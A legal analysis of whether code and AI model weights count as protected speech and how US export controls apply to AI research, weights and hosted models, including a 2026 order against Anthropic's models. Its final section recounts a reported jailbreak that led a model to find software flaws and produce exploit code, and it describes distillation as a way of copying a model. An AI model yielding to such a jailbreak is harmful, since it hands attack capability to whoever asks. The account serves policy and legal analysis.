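Philip Karn, an engineer, brought one of two similar lawsuits that ran alongside Bernstein's. He had asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a book that printed the source code of several encryption programs. The department let him export the book but not a disk with the same code. A federal judge in Washington ruled against Karn in 1996. The judge assumed the code was speech but treated the export rule as content-neutral, because officials cared about what the disk could do and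 not about any opinion it expressed. An appeals court sent the case back after the Commerce Department took over encryption exports, and the case ended without a final ruling on the constitutional question.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Officials cleared his textbook but required licences for the programs. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court called for intermediate scrutiny of the licensing rules but sent the case back without deciding whether they would pass. As Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) notes in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the Sixth Circuit required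 only that programmers could use code expressively, whereas the Ninth Circuit had looked for evidence that they did. *Junger* remains binding in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that code can be speech but still ruled against the defendant. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios sued under a copyright law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, said that protection depends on whom or what the programmer is addressing. Commands to a computer are never protected speech, a program's messages to its user might be, and code that one programmer shares with another is presumptively speech, even if it is object code. But the copyright law restricted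 Corley's program only because it could unlock a DVD, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the restriction.

A judge following *Junger* or *Corley* therefore first asks whether someone is using the code to communicate with people. If so, the First Amendment covers it and the government must justify the restriction. The judge applies strict scrutiny if the law is aimed at the ideas in the code, and intermediate scrutiny, which the government often passes, if it is aimed at what the code makes a machine do. Mark and Scher list several government victories since *Bernstein*. In 2008, for example, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but a judge in Arizona refused to dismiss the charges.

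### The gun files and the Third Circuit's test

The newest appellate ruling makes the first step harder for people who publish code. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, distributes files for making guns on a 3D printer, including one for a single-shot plastic pistol. In 2013 the State Department told it to take the files offline while officials decided whether publishing them required an export licence. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to suspend the export rules during the lawsuit because it found that the risk to national security outweighed the company's temporary loss. The court did not decide whether the files were speech.

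*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a University of Richmond law journal, describes how New Jersey continued the legal fight after Defense Distributed settled with the federal government. In 2018 the state made it a crime to give unlicensed people in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. The company challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit on February 12, 2026.

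Writing for a unanimous court, Krause agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code. But she held that it does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent, and that the person invoking it must show expression. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score, because playing music always expresses something, while code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. A capacity to teach is not enough. She borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that robbing a bank is an excellent way to show someone how to rob a bank, yet nobody has a right to do it. Under her test a judge considers:

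- the technical form of the code, such as source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating, and with whom
- what purpose the code serves
- what it communicates, if anything

Krause did not apply the test to the gun files because the company's complaint listed file types without explaining what most of them contained or how people used them. Some were text files about gun laws, which the New Jersey statute did not restrict. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add details, and it had declined. The Third Circuit therefore upheld the dismissal without deciding whether files used to print guns are speech.

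The New York Law Journal headline *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) is therefore too broad. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) more accurately reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection but made those chances depend on how expressive a judge finds the code.

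The Supreme Court may take up the disagreement. In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only code with further signs of expression. New Jersey at first chose not to respond. The Court asked for a response on September 24, and the state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By early December the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case.

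### The preprint and its training code

Current export rules do not restrict most published research. Suppose the government required a licence for new AI training methods and applied that requirement to the example preprint.

The paper itself would have a strong claim to protection. Even the State Department gave up trying to license Bernstein's paper, and Fletcher had no doubt that requiring a licence to publish equations would be a prior restraint. She thought the English instructions for Snuffle had, if anything, a better claim than the code. A preprint that explains a training method step by step is in much the same position, even if a reader could use it to build a dangerous model. The foreign co-author makes little difference, because Fletcher reasoned that export rules burden the author's own right to speak, whatever rights foreign listeners may have. The government would need to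 build the *Freedman* safeguards into any licensing scheme, and singling out one subject of research would invite strict scrutiny.

The laboratory might post its training code with the paper. An Ohio court, following *Junger*, would start from the position that source code is speech. In New Jersey, the laboratory would have to prove that its code communicates something. It could show that researchers read such code to learn exactly what an experiment did, that reviewers use it to check results, and that the comments explain the authors' choices. A few hundred lines that demonstrate the method would resemble Snuffle. A complete system that a company could run on its own chips would look more like a product, although engineers might learn from it too.

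The evidence in *Bernstein* supports Mark and Scher's view that the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms. But coverage only means that the government must give its reasons for a restriction, and Corley lost even though the First Amendment covered his code. Mark and Scher also note that Bernstein worked in a university, while a commercial laboratory's algorithms are company property. That difference probably matters less once the company wants to publish, because a company that posts its code for other researchers to study is using it much as Bernstein did.

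### Model weights

A laboratory that releases weights gives other people a working model. Mark and Scher argue that weights are not speech by comparing them to object code, but they wrongly state that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code in *Bernstein*. Fletcher expressed no opinion on it, because Snuffle involved none and neither side had offered evidence about object code's expressive uses. *Corley*, which is binding in the Second Circuit, treated object code shared between programmers as speech. The comparison therefore does not settle whether weights are speech.

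Their other argument, that nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, is weak for a similar reason, since nobody reads the numbers in a digital photograph one by one either, and photographs are plainly expressive. A better reason to distinguish weights from photographs is that a photographer chooses the image in the file, whereas the people who train a model do not choose most of what it will later write. This makes weights more like a printing press than a particular book. Even so, a free speech claim might succeed for some releases. Researchers sometimes publish weights so that others can inspect how a model works internally or check a paper's results, and under Krause's test, the laboratory could point to that use. The government would reply that most people download weights to run the model, and that a tool's educational value doesn't turn it into speech.

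One could go further and call weights simply a functional product. Nelson's dissent supports this view, and so does Krause, who compares building purely functional code to building a car engine. She also cites cases in which courts treated navigation charts as technical tools like a compass, even though charts convey information. These cases support her view less than she suggests, because most concerned compensation for accidents caused by faulty charts, and making a publisher pay for a dangerous mistake is different from forbidding publication of an accurate chart. But the engine comparison fits weights well, since a model performs tasks whether or not anyone learns anything from its parameters.

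EFF takes the opposite position. Responding to the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, it argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same speech concerns as the old encryption controls, because activists, innovators and ordinary users need these tools to communicate. But Bernstein wanted to publish work that other cryptographers would read, whereas EFF is defending people who want to use a tool. A court could accept that Bernstein had a right to publish his code without accepting that everyone has a right to obtain the best model. EFF also accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation. Its complaint that officials imposed the controls without clear and fair standards is more persuasive and closely resembles Fletcher's objection to the encryption licences. The *Freedman* safeguards apply only to speech, so to rely on them EFF would first have to show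 that the restriction burdens speech.

Whether weights count as speech may affect the procedure more than the final result. If they are not speech, the First Amendment does not require a deadline or a judge's involvement before officials block a release. If they are speech, a rule that depends on a model's size or its ability to break into computers would probably face intermediate scrutiny, and preventing serious harm would easily count as an important interest. A rule that depends on what a model will write about, such as biological weapons, would be more vulnerable. Mark and Scher think a court might treat required safety tests for such topics as restrictions on content and apply strict scrutiny, though they believe a carefully drawn rule could still survive.

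### Model outputs

Customers who use a hosted model may have a better First Amendment claim than a laboratory that wants to release weights. Mark and Scher do not expect courts to give a model speech rights of its own, but they treat its answers as the user's speech. They argue that the user still intends to express something, even if the user controls a model less than an artist controls a paintbrush and may be surprised by the result. That seems right for someone who asks for help with an article and then publishes it, but is less convincing for someone who types a short question and receives a long answer full of facts and opinions they had never considered.

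That person could rely on a right to receive information, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) when it struck down limits on the delivery of foreign political propaganda. Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom argues that the public has a right to receive AI outputs as information, and that most current proposals to regulate them would fail strict scrutiny. But the propaganda in *Lamont* had human authors. Mark and Scher point out that hearing a tree fall does not make the crash speech, so having a listener can't be enough. Krause also was not persuaded that all information is speech. Defense Distributed had quoted a 2011 Supreme Court statement to that effect, and she replied that the statement had not been necessary to the decision in that case. Barthold's argument would therefore meet more resistance in the Third Circuit than it might elsewhere.

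Model outputs that operate other machines have a much weaker claim to free speech protection. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The seller expected customers to follow the signals mechanically, and the court held that instructions of this kind were not protected speech. The court added in *Corley* that a brief human action, such as a click, does not change the analysis. A model's essay on computer security is for a person to read and judge, but commands the same model sends to a server as an agent are much closer to the trading signals in *Vartuli*. A government could restrict those commands with little risk of losing on free speech grounds.

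## The 2025 rule on model weights: what export controls leave free

Most published research needs no export licence in the United States, even if a foreign military could use it. The encryption software that Bernstein sued over is an exception. When the Commerce Department added AI model weights to its list of controlled items in January 2025, it left out any weights the developer had published. The department has since repealed that control, but its export rules, the EAR, still exclude published work and research, and these exclusions settle most export questions about AI papers.

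### What control number 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces the EAR, keeps a numbered list of controlled items. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091, which covered the parameters, or weights, of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips.

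BIS explained that training a simple network with N parameters takes about 6N operations for each piece of data, 2N to run the data forward and 4N to work backward and correct the parameters. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6ND operations, so a model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion pieces. Fine-tuning counted toward the total. If unpublished data from a single model made up more than a tenth of the training, the developer also had to count the operations spent generating that data, and often those spent training the model that produced it. Otherwise a company could have stayed under the threshold by training a new model on a bigger one's answers.

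BIS chose computing power as a rough measure of what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It controlled weights because a model is useless without them, and because anyone who has them can copy them anywhere in an instant and more easily strip out the model's safeguards. It expected that other governments could often find or reconstruct a model's design and code. The rule left these uncontrolled, along with training methods like the one in the example preprint. BIS knew that secret improvements in algorithms helped developers of closed models get more from the same chips, but it did not try to control the algorithms.

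Exporting the weights to any country required a licence, and by default BIS would refuse applications for most countries. Organisations headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive weights in most of the world without a licence if they met security conditions. This exception did not cover Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Customers could still use a hosted model from abroad.

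The rule exempted published weights and versions of them that someone had adapted privately with a modest amount of further training. BIS judged that "for now" the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. Small companies could build products on them, and independent researchers could use them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks. BIS also believed that no open model had yet exceeded the threshold. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, since there would be little reason to steal them. Each release of a stronger open model would therefore have freed some closed models from control.

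### From announcement to repeal

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13 the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. But a press release cannot repeal a regulation, and a year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) treats the announcement as a policy of non-enforcement, which the department had to submit to Congress like any other rule. A company that sent covered weights abroad without a licence in this period may therefore have broken the rule, even though the department had said it would not enforce it.

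The repeal went slowly. According to the blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the department sent a rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it in March. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies renting computing power abroad, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule effective November 19. It notes that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions the repeal removed, though some of the chip provisions survive.

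The control list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights. BIS can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, the method used for the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.

### The questions a compliance officer would ask

A company's export compliance officer would take a proposed release through these questions:

1. Does it contain technology or software, as the EAR define them?
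2. Is it published, or on its way to publication?
3. Did it arise from fundamental research?
4. If neither exclusion applies, is it on the control list?

The officer first checks whether the work is subject to the Export Administration Regulations. Work that is published or comes from fundamental research is not, so in most cases the officer never needs to ask how dangerous it is or whether it is on the control list.

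"Technology" means, roughly, information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) confirms that other information is outside the EAR. A paper reporting how often chatbots give wrong medical advice would probably not count as technology, because it doesn't explain how to build or run a chatbot. The example preprint would count, because it explains how to train a model.

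BIS classified model weights as technology, even though it described AI models as software programs in the same rule. The classification matters because the EAR treat revealing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). This doesn't apply to letting the person use a finished program in machine-readable form.

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example through a public library, an open conference or a public website. The exclusion also covers sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, to journal editors and reviewers, to conference organisers, or to researchers doing fundamental research, provided the sender intends to make it public if it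 is accepted for publication or presentation.

Authors do not need to ask BIS before posting. When BIS revised the definition, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole", because a website might be obscure or carry the material only briefly, and another warned of intentional abuse. BIS kept the rule anyway. It also agreed that the definition does not address information posted by someone other than its owner, and left such cases to other laws. It is therefore unclear how the EAR apply to weights that a thief has posted online.

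Results that are not yet public may still qualify as fundamental research. The Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The researchers must also intend to publish the particular result. The exclusion for fundamental research originally referred to "information", and when BIS proposed to write "technology" instead, 32 commenters asked it to mention software or source code too. Many argued that scientists may write their findings in a computer language as well as in English. BIS agreed, but refused to extend the exclusion to physical products.

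An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the control list rarely needs a licence, unless it is going to an embargoed country, a blacklisted recipient or a prohibited use such as a weapons programme. General methods for training AI models are not on the list. An AI laboratory's work could still fall under the entries for advanced chip technology, technology used to develop "intrusion software", or tools designed to defeat encryption. The intrusion entry has an exception for people who disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks.

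The State Department regulates military technology separately, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These also exempt information in the "public domain", but more narrowly. The exemption covers fundamental research only at accredited American universities and colleges, not at company laboratories, and it requires a government agency's prior approval for some kinds of public release. In 2015 the State Department proposed to state the approval requirement explicitly. Thirty commenters complained about the proposal to BIS, which replied that the EAR contain no such provision. The ITAR would apply to the example preprint only if its method directly concerned something on the US Munitions List, such as missile guidance.

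### How a company laboratory can lose the research exclusion

The government can restrict unclassified research, and researchers can become subject to those restrictions by losing the exclusion. In 2015, a commenter told BIS that officials could restrict government-funded research only by classifying it. BIS replied that this was incorrect because it may control unclassified technology for national security or foreign policy reasons.

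Researchers lose the exclusion mainly by giving up their freedom to publish. A contract clause that lets a sponsor veto the paper will usually do it. Some kinds of review before publication are harmless:

- a check for patentable inventions that delays the paper only temporarily
- a sponsor's check that the paper does not reveal secrets the sponsor supplied
- a federal agency's or federal research centre's normal review of its own scientists' work

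Authors who voluntarily submit their work to the US government for review also keep the exclusion, provided they publish in line with the outcome. Results that lose the exclusion qualify again once every restriction has expired or the sponsor has lifted it.

The exclusion covers a project's results but not necessarily all of its inputs. If a chip company lends a university controlled design data for an experiment, the loan may need a licence even though publishing the resulting paper won't.

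Companies can use the fundamental research exclusion on the same terms as universities. BIS removed most distinctions between kinds of institution in 2016. It still presumes that university research is fundamental, but this presumption doesn't affect cases that clearly meet or fail the definition. Applying the exclusion to an AI company is difficult because the company typically publishes some results and withholds others.

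One reading of the rule favours such a company. A note in the Code of Federal Regulations provides that a result becomes subject to the EAR "once a decision is made" to keep it proprietary. This suggests that each result is judged separately, and that a company can keep one method secret without losing the exclusion for another. A stricter reading relies on the definition itself, under which the exclusion depends on whether the researchers have accepted restrictions. Many company researchers need approval to publish from a manager, who may withhold it to protect a commercial lead. This kind of review is not among those listed as harmless.

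The stricter reading seems right for work still awaiting approval, because researchers who may still be refused permission are not free to publish. Once the work is approved, the restriction ends and the company can rely on the exclusion for that result. A laboratory that publishes selectively would be wise to decide early which projects it means to publish and to record the decision. If it waits until a project is finished, it may have shared the work with foreign colleagues for months without a clear right to the exclusion.

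### Free to post, but not to email

Oddly, these rules can restrict private sharing more than publication. Suppose a laboratory has developed a technique for building intrusion software that is on the control list, and plans to keep it as a trade secret. The laboratory could need a licence to email the technique to one colleague in China, but would not need one to post it on a public website, where anyone in China could read it.

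The 2025 rule likewise restricted some private sales of model weights but not their publication. A company selling a copy of a closed model to a single customer in Brazil might have needed a licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The company could have published the same weights online without a licence.

There are reasons to treat publication differently from private transfer. A private transfer gives an advantage to one recipient, whereas publication also helps American companies, critics and people working on defences. The government also has a much weaker claim to supervise what people tell the public than what they sell abroad. And most companies don't want to publish a valuable secret just to avoid applying for a licence, so they are unlikely to use the loophole in the most obvious way.

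Self-interest does little to stop a researcher who believes everyone should have the most capable models, or a company hoping to undercut its rivals by giving its product away, from publishing weights. If one set of published weights could cause a catastrophe, it would be hard to defend a system that examines every private sale but ignores public release. BIS based the January 2025 exemption on its assessment of open models at that time. It promised to keep monitoring the risks and did not commit to making the exemption permanent.

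### How officials could narrow the exclusions

The exclusions for publication and research are in the department's own regulations, so BIS can amend them without a new act of Congress. It can also act quickly. Both the AI Diffusion Rule and its repeal took effect before the public could comment. BIS would have to send a new rule to Congress, which could vote to disapprove it, but this review would not normally delay the rule for long.

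Encryption software is one of two kinds of file that already remain under export control after publication, although authors can release it from control by meeting certain conditions. BIS explains in the control list that it regulates this software for its "functional capacity" and not for any informational value.

The other carve-out covers files for making guns. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) set up Commerce Department control over these files, but a court order in March 2020 kept them under the State Department's rules. The transfer took effect when that order ended in May 2021, according to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021). The carve-out applies to software or technology posted online in an electronic format ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool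 to produce a gun, its frame or its receiver, so it doesn't affect an essay explaining how a pistol works.

BIS could copy this wording for AI. It would put weights above some threshold back on the control list and provide that they remain subject to the EAR even when someone posts them in ready-to-run form. It would also have to amend the research exclusion, or a laboratory could argue that its weights came from fundamental research. The 2025 rule applied to weights made abroad with American chips, so a similar new rule might require a laboratory in Paris to get a US licence before posting its own work. Foreign governments would probably object, especially since the American definition of "published" closely follows the one that the main international export control groups use.

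A developer that wanted to release its weights would sue, and much would depend on whether the court treated weights as speech. The government would cite the phrase "ready to run" as a sign that it was regulating a working machine, and that argument has a good chance after Krause's opinion in the gun-file case. The developer could quote BIS's 2025 statement that open weights help independent researchers study safety. It would also attack the procedure, because Congress has exempted export licensing from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review, and an applicant who was denied a license might have no quick way to reach a judge. *Bernstein* suggests that this defect alone might defeat the rule if weights were speech.

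A carve-out for training methods would be much harder to defend. Neither existing carve-out applies to a scientific paper. BIS's definition of publication groups formulas and algorithms with other representations "of knowledge", so the government could hardly claim that it had no interest in the ideas. A general rule also could not rest on specific evidence of imminent harm, because officials would write it before anyone had discovered most of the methods it covered.

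### Four releases under the current rules

The laboratory can post the example preprint without a licence. It could also safely send drafts to the foreign co-author, as long as the authors meant to publish. Conversations and rough notes that predate the manuscript are a little less certain, because they rely on the research exclusion, which depends on whether the researchers were free to publish. But a general training method isn't on the control list, so even without an exclusion the laboratory would have needed a licence to share it only if the co-author was in an embargoed country or on a government blacklist.

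The result for the posted paper would be the same even if the method helped people write intrusion software. Published technology is outside the EAR even if the control list mentions it, and the encryption exception applies only to software. Only the earlier private exchanges would need closer review.

A laboratory that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and lets anyone download the weights would have needed no licence under the 2025 rule and needs none today. But the weights might not count as published under the EAR if a contract forbids users to pass them on or if each user must be approved individually, even if the developer advertises the model as open. Copyright does not count as a restriction on dissemination.

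The 2025 rule also limited how much training a company could add when it privately adapted a published model. BIS's explanation of the rule put the limit at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, while the text of the regulation put it at 2.5 × 10²⁵. In both versions, the limit rose to a quarter of the computing needed to match the best published model if that was higher. A court would normally follow the regulation's text.

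A company that sends closed weights to its own foreign subsidiary is exporting them, even though they never leave the company. Neither exclusion applies, because the company keeps the weights secret. Under the 2025 rule, an American company could have sent them to a subsidiary in India without a licence if the subsidiary met the security conditions. Sending them to a subsidiary in China would have required a licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial.

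Without 4E091, the company generally needs no licence for either office. But the weights are still subject to the EAR, so the company must check who will receive them and for what purpose. It would also need a licence if BIS had sent it an is-informed letter covering the model.

If a California company explains a technique it is keeping secret to an engineer who is an Indian citizen without a US green card, the disclosure is a deemed export to India. The company needs no licence if the technique is a general training method, because such methods aren't on the control list. It might need one before explaining a technique for designing controlled chips.

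BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian. Technology counts as released only if it is actually revealed. Giving an engineer access to a folder is not a release if the engineer never opens it, and a brief look at a machine may reveal nothing. The 2025 rule on weights spared most companies these questions by exempting people who worked for firms based in the United States or a partner country.

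The EAR can begin to apply partway through a project if the company's plans change. Discussions of the chip research are outside the EAR while the company intends to publish it and leaves the engineer free to do so. Once managers decide to keep the results secret, the next technical meeting may need a licence, even if the same people are discussing the same work.

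## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

BIS can require an export licence by sending a letter to a single company, without writing a rule or adding an entry to the control list. Anthropic received such a letter on June 12, 2026, and within hours it had shut down its two most capable models for all customers worldwide. Those customers had only sent questions to Anthropic's servers and read the answers. The government withdrew the order before any court ruled on it, so whether that kind of use counts as an export is still unsettled.

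### Eighteen days

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a less powerful version of Mythos 5 that was blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

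Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its customers by nationality, so it cut off Americans too. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models, also lost access. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16.

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block on it. Anthropic did not join the lawsuit.

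On June 26, Lutnick relaxed the order to let a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, but Fable 5 stayed offline. On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Legion then dropped its lawsuit, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

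### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Officials had learned of one for Fable 5, reportedly from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reports.

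Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic says this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. The company also says officials had given it only verbal evidence.

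These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's researchers obtained code showing how to exploit the flaws, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce the results. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Spencer Fane represented Legion and so had a stake in this version, but nothing in the government's public account contradicts it. By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The weakness was therefore fixable within weeks, though that does not show how dangerous it had been.

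The disagreement is partly about what should trigger a control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controlling any model with a dangerous capability from controlling only models that add to what an adversary can already get. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is relevant only under the second approach, where it is a good defence. The government has not published a standard showing which approach it used.

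Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. If true, the report would have supported the legal grounds in Lutnick's letter better than the jailbreak did.

### The is-informed letter and its two legal grounds

An is-informed letter is a notice from BIS to one company that a named activity now needs an export licence. It takes effect immediately, without public comment, and can cover items that are not on the control list. BIS has mostly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. In August 2022, for example, Nvidia told investors that the government now required licences to sell its best AI chips there, and BIS issued general rules that October. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls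 Directive”* notes that the letters often precede broader public restrictions, and describes the method as familiar but the breadth of the Anthropic order as unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two authorities. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, is a section of the EAR on military-intelligence end uses, which are roughly the activities of military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Under this section, BIS may require a licence for specific exports if it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach one of these services, directly or by diversion.

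The possibility of diversion supports the government's case, because a ban limited to China would be easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in a friendly country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code gives the finding of risk some factual basis. But the order applied to every foreigner in every country, whatever they were doing. A power to restrict specific exports is a poor basis for banning all of them, and Lutnick did not explain why Legion's programmers in Canada posed a risk of diversion.

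The second authority, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the EAR. It directs the Commerce Department to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and it allows interim controls, including letters to individual companies. It suits a worldwide order better than the first authority because it isn't limited to military intelligence or a short list of countries.

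The difficulty is procedural, because the statute applies to technologies that the government has first identified through an interagency process with public comment. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick in a June 18 letter whether the department had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler testified in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not require one. That may be true of a letter under section 744.22, but it is a weak answer for an interim control under the 2018 Act unless the department can point to an earlier identification that covers these models.

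Section 744.22 lets the department act quickly by letter, but only for a narrow purpose. The 2018 Act covers a much wider range of technology but requires steps the department seems to have skipped.

Control number 4E091 was formally still on the Commerce Control List in June, although Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as already gone. It would not have stopped foreigners from using a hosted model.

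### Is an answer an export?

A company can export technology by sending it out of the country or by releasing it to a foreigner in the United States, which is called a deemed export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might have wanted to control: the weights, the use of the running model, and the model's answers.

Export law fits model weights best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warns that such a control might have kept away some of the researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

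If one of Legion's Canadian programmers types a question into Fable 5 while visiting Boston, the government can call this a deemed export only if it shows that Anthropic released technology or source code. A release must reveal the technology or code, but the programmer sees an answer on a screen and learns almost nothing about the model's weights, design or code.

The EAR's treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. The deemed export rule covers a program's source code but not its object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source from it. A customer of a hosted model receives even less than someone who has a program's object code.

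If the programmer goes home to Toronto, the object code rule no longer helps, because sending a program abroad is an export whether it is source code or object code. But the programmer would be using Anthropic's models remotely, and Anthropic would not be sending a program to Toronto. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that cloud companies have relied widely on these opinions, and that the opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent the letter. An agency may change its position, but a private letter that doesn't mention the old one is a poor way to do it.

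The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, selling unlimited answers might look like handing over the model gradually.

This argument has some force against a customer who sends millions of systematic queries, but very little against an ordinary user, whose questions could never produce a copy of the model. *Harvard Law Review* compares distillation to the reverse engineering of object code, which is also possible but laborious. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be cheaper and doesn't require recovering the original weights. Still, the test in BIS's own rule is what a transfer reveals, and a risk of copying would more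 naturally justify limits on bulk use than a ban on all foreigners.

Rozenshtein suggests a way around the problem of release. If a model explains how to build a controlled cyberattack tool, its answer might be controlled technology, because the EAR's definition of technology covers information needed to develop an item. Anthropic would clearly have released that answer, because the user can read it.

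This theory works for some answers. An engineer who emailed a customer abroad original instructions for building controlled intrusion software could need a licence, and it is hard to see why the result should change if a model wrote them. But the theory does not support Lutnick's order, which named the two models without identifying any type of answer or any controlled item that an answer might help someone build. Most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. An answer that only repeats published information would also fall outside the EAR, and Anthropic maintains that people already knew about the flaws in the demonstration.

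To justify a total ban, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Rozenshtein recognises that the case would then depend on how well the filters worked, which was the point in dispute. *Harvard Law Review* adds that answers nobody has yet requested are only potential technology, and BIS does not treat potential access as a release.

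Anthropic could not have relied on the published exclusion for the models themselves, though *Harvard Law Review* considers that argument plausible. The models were not published, because Anthropic kept the weights secret and no customer was free to pass the model on. A product can have hundreds of millions of users and still be unpublished.

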